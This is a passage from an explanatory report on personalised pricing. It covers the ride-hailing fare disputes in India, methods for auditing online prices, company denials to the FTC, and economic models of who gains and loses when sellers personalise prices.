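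One pair of fares can't show whether the phone affects the price. The colleague believed that both phones had the same route, but a phone's location estimate can be off by several metres, which may be enough to change the pick-up point. Also, thousands of people can compare fares on two phones, and those who see the same fare on both have little reason to post. Even if the phone made no difference to fares, a few people would find the iPhone much more expensive, and their posts are the ones that go viral.

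The Times of India ran a better test, checking identical routes in Chennai on iPhones and Android phones at the same moment. According to NewsX, it found higher fares on the iPhones, mostly for short single rides. The consistency is some evidence against timing as the cause, because a delay of a few seconds should make the Android phone more expensive about as often. But NewsX doesn't say how many comparisons the newspaper made, and it calls the results inconclusive. It also doesn't say whether the testers swapped accounts between phones. If they didn't, the accounts could explain the gap.

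Uber again denied the accusation and attributed the differences to demand, time and distance. Ola, its main Indian competitor, didn't answer the newspaper. The head of Fastrack, a competing ride-hailing company in Chennai, said that adjusting fares to a customer's phone was technically possible, as it is for almost any app.

All these comparisons used the fare that the app showed before the ride. The Fudan students, who paid for their rides, found that the final charge was generally higher than the estimate everywhere except Shenzhen. Indian testers who checked only the estimate may have missed differences that appeared in the final charge, or recorded differences that disappeared from it.

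Pralhad Joshi, India's consumer affairs minister, said in December that the practice looked at first sight like an unfair trade practice, and asked the Central Consumer Protection Authority to investigate (NDTV, 2025). The authority wrote to both companies on 10 January 2025 (Department of Consumer Affairs, *Fare Disparity by Cab Companies*, 2025), and Joshi announced the notices on 23 January. In the days before the announcement, a Delhi entrepreneur had posted further comparisons on X, this time across battery levels as well as devices (Kumar, *Differential pricing*, 2025).

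In replies quoted by MotorBeam, Ola said it had "a homogenous pricing structure for identical trips" and did not distinguish between operating systems, and Uber said, "We do not set fares based on the phone model used by riders." Both companies clearly denied the main accusation, and a false denial would be risky while a regulator was asking for an explanation. However, Uber's statement covers fares but not discounts, where the Fudan survey found its gap. Fares based on a customer's past rides could also be higher on average for iPhone owners, even if the software ignored the phone.

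In March 2025 Joshi told parliament that Ola and Uber had denied the allegations and that the matter had gone to the authority's director general for a detailed investigation (Inc42, *Govt Orders Detailed Probe Into Ola, Uber Over Differential Pricing*, 2025). An investigator with access to the pricing software could check whether it uses the type of phone as an input, and compare what iPhone and Android customers paid for similar rides. No ruling on device-based fares appears to have followed. The authority did fine Ola one million rupees for a different practice, inviting passengers in the app to offer extra money before a ride. Thyagarajan, in *Ola's extra pay for faster rides feature doesn't work*, reports that the authority found no evidence that paying more improved a passenger's chance of getting a car.

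## How outsiders test for personalised prices

In a price audit, outsiders request the same item through different accounts or devices and compare the prices. The fare comparisons in India and the two-account hotel search in China were simple audits with ambiguous results. A careful audit varies only one customer trait between requests, and also measures how much prices differ between identical customers.

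### Twin accounts and background noise

To test whether a hotel site charges phone users more than laptop users, testers search for the same room on both devices at the same moment, because rooms sell out and prices change. They route both searches through the same city, because some sites price by location. They use new accounts with the same settings, so only the device differs.

The prices can still differ for other reasons. A large site runs on several data centres, and one may update its prices slightly before another. The site may also be testing prices at random. So the testers add a third account that matches the laptop account exactly. Any price gap between these two accounts is noise, because they have no differences for the site to act on.

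| | Laptop | Twin laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $100 | $104 | $105 |
| Day 2 | $103 | $99 | $100 |
| Day 3 | $101 | $105 | $102 |
| Day 4 | $104 | $100 | $101 |
| Average | $102 | $102 | $102 |

On the first day, the phone's price is 5% higher than the laptop's, and testers without a twin account might well publish that difference. But the twin, which uses an identical laptop, also sees a price 4% higher than the first laptop's. Over the four days, the two laptops' prices differ by about 4% every time, with sometimes one higher and sometimes the other, and all three accounts average $102. If the site added 5% for phones, the phone's average would be about $107.

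Repeating the test over many days helps because random price gaps partly cancel out. If two identical test profiles typically see prices 4% apart on a single day, their 16-day averages will typically differ by 1%, and a real 5% premium would stand out.

Repeating a comparison over many days averages out noise only if the noise changes from day to day. A site that tests prices often puts each visitor in a group and keeps them there, so two matched accounts in different groups can be shown different prices for weeks. Testers then need many pairs of accounts as well as many days.

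### The Northeastern audit of 2014

In spring 2014, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues ran 20 searches on each of 10 large American retailers and six travel sites. Their paper, *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, added twin controls to a method that earlier researchers had used.

In the first part, 300 people recruited online ran searches in their own browsers, with whatever cookies they had picked up. Each time one of them searched, a computer in Boston ran the same search twice with no cookies. The researchers treated the difference between these two searches as noise, and attributed any difference beyond that in the person's results to the person's browser.

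On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had mismatched prices. On the sites with more mismatches, real users saw higher prices on average than the clean searches returned. In one case, a user saw a hotel at $633 when both clean searches returned $565. Between 2% and 12% of users, depending on the site, saw mismatches regularly, many of them on several sites.

Sites that charge more to people they recognise would produce this pattern. But the researchers couldn't tell which traits mattered, because real people differ in too many ways at once. So they created fake accounts and changed one trait at a time.

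| Site | Trait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logged in | About 5% of hotels differed in price, on average $12 cheaper |
| Travelocity | Browsing on an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were around $15 cheaper |
| Home Depot | Browsing on Android | About 6% of prices differed, on average 41 cents higher |
| Home Depot | Any mobile browser | More expensive products near the top |
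| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | A different order, unrelated to price |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | None (random groups) | Some groups saw more expensive hotels first |

Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave members lower prices, and Travelocity did the same for Apple users, the opposite of what most complaints allege. Cheaptickets and Orbitz labelled their member prices, but Travelocity did not tell customers on its pages that their device had changed the price.

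The twin accounts were most useful on Expedia, where they never matched each other. Each account matched a set of apparently unrelated ones, and the matches lasted for weeks. The researchers suspected a random test, so they looked at an account that deleted its cookies after every request. Expedia assigned it to a group again with each request, and it landed in the largest one 62% of the time. The Windows 7 and Mac accounts had fallen into different groups. Without a twin account to compare, the team could have wrongly reported that Expedia treats Mac users differently, a believable result two years after the Orbitz story.

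The researchers also tested whether purchase history affected prices. Every night for a week, they used one account on each travel site to book the cheapest room or car and another to book the most expensive, and they later cancelled the bookings. The cheapest hotel rooms averaged $108 a night and the most expensive averaged $329. They found no site that then quoted the two accounts different prices, although a week of bookings is a much shorter record than a regular customer's.

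Orbitz confirmed its member discounts, and Expedia confirmed that it ran tests on its users. Expedia denied charging customers different prices for rental cars, but could not explain the differences the audit had found.

### Fingerprints and mystery shoppers

Hupperich and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Online Price Differentiation*, tested whether prices on travel sites depended on the visitor's device. A browser reveals settings such as its language and screen size, and the combination can be distinctive enough to work as a fingerprint. The researchers built a scanner that copied the fingerprints of real machines and used it to collect prices from the sites. Prices varied with the country a request seemed to come from, but the researchers found no systematic pricing by fingerprint.

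The European Commission's 2018 market study on personalised pricing sent mystery shoppers to 160 websites in eight countries that sold flights, hotels, sports shoes or televisions. Prices for identical products differed in about 6% of cases, by a median of less than 1.6%. Gaps this small could easily include some noise. Around three in five of the sites changed the order of offers, so steering was much more common than price differences.

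These results describe online shops between 2014 and 2018. Since then, sellers have gained better prediction software and moved more of their sales into apps, which are harder for outsiders to scan than web pages.

### Instacart's price groups

Groundwork Collaborative and its partners tested Instacart with volunteers instead of software. In four of the five sessions, shoppers joined a video call, chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts and sent in screenshots. In the fifth, they sat in one conference room about a mile from the store. The results looked the same in both formats, so the shoppers' locations probably didn't cause the price differences.

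Patterns in the shoppers' prices served a similar purpose to twin accounts, which the testers did not have. At a Target store in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. The basket totalled $81.24 for about a quarter of shoppers, $83.82 for nearly another quarter and $86.78 for 5%. A glitch or a price change during the call would be unlikely to produce such consistent groups across a whole basket.

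A random price test would produce groups like these, and so would software that sorted customers by predicted willingness to pay. Checking who is in each group can distinguish the two, so it matters that the researchers found no significant link between shoppers' groups and their traits.

That check had 193 usable submissions. If shoppers' totals typically differed from the average by 2%, comparing the richer half of shoppers with the poorer half would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. That would probably have been enough to detect a premium of several per cent for high earners, but not one of half a per cent.

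The evidence therefore fits Instacart's account of random tests better than it fits personalised pricing. Nothing in the results showed that the higher prices went to people willing to pay more.

The test also couldn't show whether the programme raised prices overall. Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest of four prices for a box of Wheat Thins, $4.89. If that was the standard price, the other shoppers were getting discounts. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest totals, which suggests that the others saw marked-up prices.

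The estimate that the practice could cost a family $1,200 a year needs similar care. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners multiplied a typical gap of about 7% between basket totals by Instacart's estimate of a family's yearly grocery bill, $17,424. The result is roughly the difference between what a family would spend if it always got the highest prices and if it always got the lowest. A family in short random tests would get a mix of high and low prices.

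When Instacart ended its price-testing programme in December 2025, it said that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. The company told Consumer Reports, for *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, that grocers and food brands could still test different discounts on customers. It had also told the testers that brands may use behavioural data to choose discounts. A repeat of the original test could therefore find identical prices even if customers paid different amounts after coupons.

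### What the companies deny

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices. *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (Wenk, 2026) and KSL's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* include replies and earlier statements from five of the companies.

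| Company | What it denies | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Fare products with individualised offers based on personal data | Charges other than fares, such as bags |
| JetBlue | Using personal information or browsing history to set individual prices | Discount codes, and the order in which customers see fares |
| Instacart | Using consumers' personal information to set prices | Discounts that brands target at particular shoppers |
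| Walmart | Different prices based on income, shopping history, urgency or what a customer might pay | Prices that independent merchants set on its website |
| Target | Using personal information to raise prices | Using it to lower prices for some customers |

Target's statement leaves the most room for personalised pricing. It doesn't rule out using private coupons to price by willingness to pay, because a seller that does this never raises anybody's price. This doesn't mean that Target does so.

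Delta's October statement repeats one from its 2025 letter answering questions from three senators. In that letter, Delta (2025) went further and wrote that its ticket pricing never takes personal data into account. Delta was testing software from Fetcherr, which it said used aggregated purchase data to recommend fares to its analysts. It also pointed out that anyone can compare its fares without logging in. Auditors can test this part of the denial by requesting the same fare at the same moment from a logged-in and a logged-out browser.

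A November 2025 letter to Delta from the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025) quotes an earlier remark by the airline's Glen Hauenstein that AI would tailor fares to "that flight, on that time, to you, the individual". Unless Hauenstein was speaking loosely, this is hard to reconcile with Delta's written answer to senators that it has no plans for individual prices. The written answer probably deserves more weight, because a false answer to senators would be much riskier for the company than a loose remark.

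Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in September 2026, "We don't set different prices based on who you are". *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Furner also promised that the company's shopping assistant, Sparky, would not hide cheaper products that meet a customer's needs. This promise covers steering, which the other four statements don't mention. It is harder to check than a shelf price because two customers rarely have the same conversation with a chatbot.

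*Walmart CEO addresses dynamic pricing concerns* (James, 2026) reports that critics have pointed to a Walmart patent that they think could allow personal prices. A patent is evidence that a company had an idea, but not that it uses it. In October, Walmart published another letter, which disputed claims by Lindsay Owens, a co-author of the Instacart report (Chain Store Age, *Walmart once again defends its pricing policy; disputes author's claims*, 2026).

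### Why audits miss so much

An audit can find personalised prices but can't prove that a site has none, as Hannak and colleagues acknowledged. In their study, real users' results on Sears and Newegg differed from those of the clean searches, but none of the fake accounts reproduced the differences. The cause could have been something the researchers didn't vary, such as browsing on other sites.

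The main weakness of these tests is their use of new accounts, which lack the purchase history that the returning-customer premium depends on. Testers can build up a history, but this takes time and money, and the software may not classify an account with a week of bookings as a loyal customer. Websites can also detect automated browsers and may show them the standard price.

Audits also tend to compare the wrong amounts. The Northeastern team left out tax, delivery and coupons. In the Instacart test, every shopper saw the same $4.99 price for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Someone who recorded only final prices would have missed the difference in apparent discounts.

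Testers who change one trait at a time can miss a pricing rule that depends on several traits together. Suppose a seller charges 10% more only to iPhone owners who are members and have searched for the item before. Testers who start from a plain Android account and change one of these traits at a time will find no effect. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would take 1,024 accounts, plus any twins.

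A model may also base its price on many weak signals. The ZipRecruiter model had 266 weights. If 30 traits each raise a price by 0.3%, a customer with all of them pays about 9% more than a customer with none, but noise of 4% would hide the effect of any single trait.

Testers can make better use of their accounts by giving each one a random mix of traits. About half the accounts then have any given trait, so every account helps measure every trait. But if prices typically differ from the average by 4%, detecting an effect of 0.3% would still take between 5,000 and 6,000 accounts.

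Simultaneous requests also fail to detect Shiller's discreet method, in which the seller changes the public price to suit one customer. Testers who all check at the same moment see the same price. To detect the method, they would have to record the price over time and see whether it changes when particular customers arrive.

### Real shoppers and company records

Real shoppers have the histories that fake accounts lack. *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet* (Mikians and colleagues, 2012) outlined a large watchdog system that shoppers could use to detect price differences. A browser extension called $heriff followed, and *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) reports a three-month trial of it. Shoppers pointed the researchers to suspicious products and helped the software find the price on each page. The trial found persistent price differences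 between locations.

Software like this would also reduce mistakes. The Instacart testers had to discard more than half of their submissions, partly because volunteers chose the wrong size, quantity or store. An extension can record the exact product and could run a clean search at the same time, as the Northeastern researchers did. But volunteers would have to share their shopping data, and people who already suspect a seller may be the most eager to join.

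Real shoppers also differ in many ways at once, which again makes it hard to tell what causes a price difference. If members of a loyalty programme pay more than non-members, the cause might be the membership or the habits of people who join. Testers could separate these by choosing at random which volunteers join, then comparing what the two groups pay over the following months.

An investigator with access to a company's pricing software and sales records could learn things that they couldn't from outside tests. They could run the software on a real customer's data, change only the phone or the loyalty tier, and run it again. They could also check what people paid after coupons and fees. Neither step would require guessing which of hundreds of traits to test.

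The FTC's first study, in 2024, covered companies that sell pricing tools. Wenk reports that the agency now says it "learned nothing" from that study about actual pricing decisions. The October 2026 orders go to companies that may use such tools, whose answers are not due before 12 December 2026. New York's attorney general took a narrower approach in January 2026, asking Instacart about its agreements with 14 grocers and brands.

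A company's written answers are weaker evidence than its data, since the company chooses how to describe its system. An agency that also had shoppers' receipts could find those purchases in the company's records and check whether the company's explanation predicts what each person paid.

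## Who gains and who loses in economic theory

Whether personalised prices make customers better or worse off depends on the prices they would otherwise have faced, which even a perfect audit of what each customer paid would not show. Economists use models to compare profit, consumer surplus and total surplus under personalised and uniform pricing. In these models, the result depends mostly on how many people a uniform price keeps from buying and on which sellers have the data.

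### One seller and a group that goes without

In the earlier example of ten buyers who value an item at $100 and twenty who value it at $60, a second price only moved $400 from buyers to the seller. If the numbers are reversed, twenty buyers value the item at $100 and ten at $60, and it still costs $20 to supply. The seller would make a profit of 30 × $40 = $1,200 at a uniform price of $60 and 20 × $80 = $1,600 at $100, so it charges $100. The other ten buyers go without, although each values the item at $40 more than it costs to supply.

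A seller that can tell the groups apart keeps the $100 price for one group and charges the ten buyers in the other $60. Its profit rises to $2,000, and nobody pays more than before. Consumers gain nothing, because everyone pays what the item is worth to them. If the seller charges $90 and $54 instead, profit is $1,740 and consumer surplus is $260, so the seller and both groups do better than under the uniform price.

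### The output test

Price discrimination can't raise total surplus unless the seller sells more, which rules out many claims that it benefits society as a whole. This test goes back to Schmalensee's *Output and welfare implications of monopolistic third-degree price discrimination* (1980), and Hal Varian proved a more general version in 1985.

To see why it works, imagine a seller that replaces a uniform price of $40 with separate prices for two groups. Anyone who now starts buying values the item at less than $40, since they refused it at that price. Anyone who stops buying values it at $40 or more. A new customer therefore adds at most $40 minus the supply cost to total surplus, and a lost customer removes at least that much. With a constant cost per item, this gives

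change in total surplus ≤ (uniform price − cost) × change in the number sold

In the iPhone example, the uniform price was $20, a ride cost $10 to supply, and a fifth of riders stopped riding. The formula gives a loss in total surplus of at least $2 per rider, and the loss in the example is exactly $2.

Total surplus can fall even when sales stay the same. Suppose group A has 100 people with valuations spread evenly from $0 to $100, group B has 60 people with valuations spread evenly from $0 to $60, and the product costs nothing to supply.

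| | $40 for everyone | $50 for A, $30 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to A | 60 | 50 |
| Sales to B | 20 | 30 |
| Profit | $3,200 | $3,400 |
| Consumer surplus | $2,000 | $1,700 |
| Total surplus | $5,200 | $5,100 |

The seller loses ten customers in group A who value the item at $45 on average and gains ten in group B who value it at $35 on average, so total surplus falls by 10 × $10 = $100. Pigou showed in 1920 that price discrimination does not change total output when both groups have straight demand lines, as they do here, and both buy at the uniform price.

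Price discrimination can raise total surplus only if it increases total sales, and even then surplus may fall. According to Cowan's *When does third-degree price discrimination reduce social welfare*, total surplus rises if the demand curve bends more sharply for the group that gets the lower price and the two prices are close together. The lower price then brings in many new buyers, and little surplus is lost by selling to people who value the product less than others who don't buy it.

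Cowan, in *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination*, finds that group prices lower total surplus for most standard demand curves, including the logit, when one group's curve is a shifted or stretched version of the other's. The demand curves of Ben and Ana, the customers in the earlier logit example, differ in this way. When their prices change from $67 each to $60 for Ben and $83 for Ana, Ben's expected surplus rises by about $3.20 and Ana's falls by about $6.40. The seller gains about $1.80, so total surplus falls by around $1.40.

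### Segments that would help consumers

The results so far are for fixed customer groups. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) ask what could happen if someone could sort customers into any segments.

If a seller with no supply cost has 18 customers, six of whom value an item at $1, six at $2 and six at $3, the most profitable uniform price is $2. It earns $24, or 4/3 of a dollar per customer, while a price of $1 or $3 would earn $18. At $2, consumer surplus is $6, or 1/3 of a dollar per customer, and the six people who value the item at $1 don't buy.

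Now sort the same people into three segments and let the seller choose the best price for each.

| Segment | Value it at $1 | Value it at $2 | Value it at $3 | Profit at $1 | Profit at $2 | Profit at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values | 6 | 2 | 4 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| $2 and $3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| $2 only | 0 | 3 | 0 | $3 | $6 | $0 |

In each segment, a price equal to the lowest customer value sells to everybody and earns as much as any other price. If the seller charges $1 in the all-values segment and $2 in the others, its profit is still $24. Consumer surplus doubles to $12, or about $0.67 per customer, because all 18 people now buy. The method groups enough low-value customers with the high-value ones to make a low price worth charging.

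The seller could also charge the highest price that earns as much, which is $3 in the first two segments and $2 in the last. It would again make $24, but only nine people would buy and consumer surplus would be zero. So the same segments can produce the best or the worst result for consumers. Slightly different segments remove the ambiguity. If one segment contains everyone who values the item at $1, two of the $2 customers and three of the $3 customers, the seller strictly prefers to charge it $1. The seller then charges the remaining customers $2, for a total profit of $25 and consumer surplus of $11.

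Bergemann and colleagues prove that a market can be segmented to produce any combination of profit and consumer surplus that meets three conditions. Consumer surplus can't be negative, profit can't be lower than under the best uniform price, and their sum can't exceed the total gains from trade. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) shows that some outcomes require the seller to choose randomly between two equally profitable prices, which the original paper had said was never necessary. This correction doesn't change the main result.

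A seller who controlled the data would not choose the segments that help consumers. It would earn $24 with those segments, the same as with no data, but $36 if it separated the three kinds of customer completely. A company that sells data to shops also has a reason to sell as much detail as possible, because shops will pay for data that raises their profit. Only a third party, such as a platform that wants to attract shoppers or is under pressure from a regulator, would choose the segments that help consumers. It would also have to stop the seller from learning more about customers than which segment they are in.

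Customers might not cooperate either, because everyone has a reason to try to get into the cheapest segment. In the example, some people who value the item at $3 pay $1 and others pay $2. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) finds that when a seller has several products, the best result for consumers is guaranteed only if the seller would always profit most by offering just its top product. A shop that profits from also selling a basic version may not meet that condition.

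The theorem shows that better data doesn't have to hurt customers when there is only one seller. It doesn't show how likely a seller is to use segments that help customers, and the seller has an incentive to choose segments that don't.

### Rivals who both have the data

Competition can change the result completely. In the poaching model, the two sellers had no supply cost and each charged $30 under uniform pricing. Suppose each now knows exactly where every customer is on the line between them.

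A customer a quarter of the way from A to B values buying from A $15 more than buying from B. B is willing to cut its price to zero to win them, so A can charge at most $15. In general, a customer at distance *x* from the nearer seller pays $30 × (1 − 2*x*). Customers at the ends still pay $30, and those near the middle pay almost nothing. The average price falls from $30 to $15 and nobody pays more. Everyone still buys from the seller they prefer, so consumers gain exactly what the sellers lose.

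Thisse and Vives (1988) found in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* that sellers won't avoid this by sticking to uniform prices, even if they can commit to a uniform price beforehand. The table shows each seller's profit in the example, averaged over all customers in the market. When only one seller personalises its prices, the other posts its price first.

| | B charges a uniform price | B personalises |
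|---|---|---|
| A charges a uniform price | A $15.00, B $15.00 | A $3.75, B $16.88 |
| A personalises | A $16.88, B $3.75 | A $7.50, B $7.50 |

A and B each earn more by personalising, whatever the other does, so they end up with $7.50 each, although each would make $15 if neither personalised.

The result depends on the order in which sellers set prices. A later paper with almost the same title, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, supposes that the personalising seller sets its prices first. If customers don't value the product much, both sellers may then charge uniform prices, or both may personalise. If customers value it highly, one seller charges a uniform price and the other personalises. Online, a seller with good data can probably change prices faster than its rivals, which is closer to the order that Thisse and Vives used.

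### Favourites and second choices

The price war also depends on customers' tastes being evenly spread and on everyone buying something. Rhodes and Zhou (2024) drop both assumptions in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*. Each customer in their model has a valuation for each seller's product, and all sellers know these valuations.

A seller that knows it is the customer's favourite charges the highest price that still keeps them from switching to their second choice, which the rival offers at cost. The customer therefore gets the same surplus as if they had bought their second choice at cost. Under uniform pricing, they buy their favourite at a price above cost. The table compares the two outcomes for four customers, assuming a supply cost of $20 and a uniform price of $40.

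| Value of favourite | Value of second choice | Personalised price | Surplus at uniform price | Surplus at personalised price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $95 | $25 | $60 | $75 |
| $100 | $50 | $70 | $60 | $30 |
| $60 | $15 | $60 | $20 | $0 |
| $35 | $30 | $25 | $0 | $10 |

The first two customers value their favourite equally, but one pays $25 and the other $70. The price depends on how much more they value the favourite than the next option. A rich customer who would buy from either shop can therefore pay less than under a uniform price, while a choosy customer pays more. The customer with the $60 favourite values no other option above its cost, so the favourite's seller has a monopoly over them. The last customer buys only because the price is personalised.

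Rhodes and Zhou find that personalised prices lower total profit and raise consumer surplus if everyone would buy at the uniform price. The result requires customers with weak preferences to be common enough relative to those with strong ones, which most standard models assume. Total surplus doesn't change, because everyone was already buying their favourite product.

If the uniform price keeps many people from buying, the effect can reverse. Personalised pricing then brings in more buyers and raises total surplus, but sellers can take more than the whole increase, leaving customers worse off overall. This is more likely when supply costs are high, because customers have fewer alternatives that they value above cost. Sellers also absorb part of a cost increase under uniform pricing, whereas personalised prices pass all of it on to customers who have a second choice worth buying.

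In simulations with two sellers, personalised prices started to raise profit once the uniform price excluded between 11% and 18% of people, depending on how valuations were distributed. They started to hurt consumers once it excluded between 18% and 29%. For each of these distributions, both sellers and consumers gained when the share excluded was between the two thresholds. This pattern does not hold for every distribution. With an exponential distribution, consumers lost whenever the uniform price excluded anybody.

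More sellers help consumers, because each customer is then more likely to find two products they like. Consumers gained only with seven or more sellers in one simulation, but three were enough in another.

The technology industry association CCIA defends personalised grocery prices by citing the result for markets where everybody buys, since nearly everyone buys groceries. But people can buy groceries without buying a particular item or paying for delivery, so a delivery app's prices may still stop many people from buying. The argument also holds only if competing grocers have equally good data and shoppers compare their prices.

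In the long run, the number of sellers can also change. Under personalised pricing, a new seller earns exactly the value it adds for customers who like its product best, so sellers enter whenever that value exceeds the cost of entry. Under uniform pricing, some of a new seller's profit comes from taking rivals' customers, and it may not capture all the value it creates. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that consumers gain from personalised prices if competition from new sellers drives profits down to zero. They add that consumers may not gain in markets with room for only one or two sellers, and that the cost of collecting data may leave room for only one.

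### When only one seller has the data

Consumers can do worst when only some sellers can personalise prices. Suppose a customer values shop B's headphones at $90 and shop A's at $70, and each pair costs either shop $20. If both shops charge $40, the customer buys from B and has a surplus of $50. If both have data on the customer, A offers its headphones at $20, B has to charge $40 to keep the customer, and the surplus is again $50.

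If only B has data and A still posts a price of $40, buying from A would leave the customer $30 better off. B can then charge $60 and leave them better off by the same $30. Every customer in this two-shop market ends up as well off as if they had bought from A at its posted price.

B can also win customers who prefer A. Someone who values A's headphones at $85 and B's at $75 would get a surplus of $45 from A. B can match that by charging $30, which is still above its cost. The customer is no worse off but buys a product they value $10 less, and total surplus falls by $10.

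The overall effect on consumers depends on how far A cuts its posted price in response. In the line example, A cuts it from $30 to $15, which leaves consumers better off than under uniform pricing but worse off than when both sellers personalise. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations of markets where costs were low and most people bought, consumers did worst when only one seller had the data.

In such markets, a rule that makes the seller with the best data share it or stop personalising prices could help consumers. When costs are high, each seller is nearly a monopolist over its own customers, so data sharing would help more sellers take their customers' surplus. Limiting personalised pricing would then be better for consumers.

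The FTC's draft policy concludes from the limited research that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated, and cites Rhodes and Zhou among its sources. The draft accurately describes their finding about markets where only some sellers have data. But they also find that consumers benefit when all sellers personalise perfectly and everyone buys, so the FTC's general conclusion has to rest on other studies. That conclusion is most likely to hold for a seller with few rivals.

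### Choosing what to reveal

Privacy rules often let customers decide whether a company may use their data. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, studied whether this choice lowers prices. In their model, customers can prove facts about themselves but can't lie, and sellers draw conclusions from what customers hide.

A single seller with no supply cost faces customers whose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Without any data, the seller charges $50, earning an average profit of $25 per customer and leaving an average consumer surplus of $12.50. If customers can only reveal their exact valuation or nothing, the choice never helps them. Anyone who reveals pays their full valuation, so customers who value the item above the price for people who hide will also hide. The hidden group then includes all the highest-value customers, so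 its price never falls below $50. It can even rise to $100 if the seller assumes that anyone who hides has the highest valuation, in which case everyone reveals and consumer surplus is zero.

Customers do better if they can prove that their valuation lies within a range. Those with valuations above $50 prove only that theirs is between $50 and $100, those with valuations between $25 and $50 prove that theirs is in that range, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one above. The most profitable price for each range is its lowest value, so everyone buys and nobody pays more than $50. The average price, which is also the seller's average profit per customer, is $33.33, and average consumer surplus rises to $16.67.

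This is less than the $25 that the best possible segments would give consumers, because customers have to want to send the message that puts them in their group. The result also depends on reliable proof. Someone who values the item at $51 pays $50, while someone who values it at $49 pays $25, so the first person could save $25 with a forged certificate. And customers need to use the same ranges, since the seller may treat any unusual message as a sign of a high valuation.

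When sellers compete, customers can gain from an all-or-nothing choice about revealing their position, as long as they can choose separately for each seller. In the line example, the quarter of customers nearest each end do best by revealing their position to the distant seller and hiding it from the nearer one. The distant seller drops its price to zero. The nearer seller knows only that the customer is somewhere in the quarter closest to it, and does best by charging everyone there $15. Customers in the middle reveal their position to both sellers and pay between $0 and $15.

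| | Highest price | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | $30 | $30.00 |
| Both sellers know everything | $30 | $15.00 |
| Customers choose what each seller sees | $15 | $11.25 |

Ali and colleagues show that every customer can also gain from such a choice when tastes are concentrated in the middle rather than spread evenly. With tastes distributed this way, customers with strong preferences would pay more than the uniform price if they had no choice.

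In practice, customers find it hardest to hide from their favourite shop, because it already has their purchase history. A consent button on a rival's website doesn't remove those records. To follow this strategy, regular customers would need to be able to use the shop anonymously or have it delete its records. The strategy would also fail if data brokers passed on to the favourite shop what customers had revealed to its rival.

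### Equal prices across protected groups

A rule may also restrict the prices themselves. In *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, Strack and Yang (2025) consider a single seller who knows every customer's valuation but must treat two groups, such as women and men, alike. Among customers who cost the same to serve, each price must be equally common in both groups. This is stricter than forbidding the seller to use gender as an input, because other data could serve as a proxy for gender.

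The seller's best response is to pair each member of one group with a member of the other and charge both the same price. Suppose the item costs the seller $20, the two members of group L value it at $30 and $70, and the two members of group H value it at $80 and $100. The seller pairs the $70 member with the $80 member and charges both $70. It pairs the $30 member with the $100 member and charges both $100, though only the second will buy. This satisfies the rule because each group sees one price of $70 and one of $100.

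Profit is $180, compared with $200 without the rule and $150 at the best uniform price of $70. The customer who values the item at $80 keeps $10, the one who values it at $100 keeps nothing, and the one who values it at $30 doesn't buy. Strack and Yang find more generally that people with middling valuations keep some surplus, those with high valuations lose theirs, and those with low valuations don't buy. Either group can be the one that gains more from the rule. A group that makes up more of the market tends to keep less, because the seller has more reason to fit its prices to that group.

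A stricter rule would require both groups to buy equally often and to pay the same prices when they do. In the example, the seller would sell to L's members at $30 and $70 and would have to charge H's members the same prices. H's surplus would rise from $10 to $80, while L's would stay at zero. In the general model, L loses surplus and H gains it. H may be the richer group or the one with fewer alternatives, so the rule's effect on the disadvantaged group depends on why the two groups' valuations differ.

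### Results by type of market

The table compares each case with a uniform price, except the last row, which uses unrestricted personalised prices as the baseline.

| Market | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller knows every valuation | Rises | Falls to zero | Rises if the uniform price kept people out, otherwise unchanged |
| One seller sets group prices and sells no more than before | Rises | Falls | Falls or stays the same |
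| One seller sets group prices and sells more | Rises | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| One seller, with segments chosen to help consumers | Unchanged | Rises as far as possible | Reaches its maximum |
| One seller, and customers can prove a range | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| All competing sellers have data and everyone already buys | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| All competing sellers have data and the uniform price keeps many people out | Rises | Falls | Rises |
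| Only some sellers have data and nearly everyone buys | Usually rises | Often falls | Falls |
| Competing sellers, and customers choose what each one sees | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| One seller must charge protected groups equal prices | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays at zero | Falls or stays the same |

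## What field experiments and a ban show

In theory, personalised pricing can help or hurt customers, so researchers have to measure its effect in real markets. They can do this if a company varies its prices at random, as ZipRecruiter did in 2015, or opens its records, as a taxi app in Prague did. The UK provides a third kind of evidence, because since 2022 its financial regulator has banned insurers from charging loyal customers more.

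### The ZipRecruiter experiments

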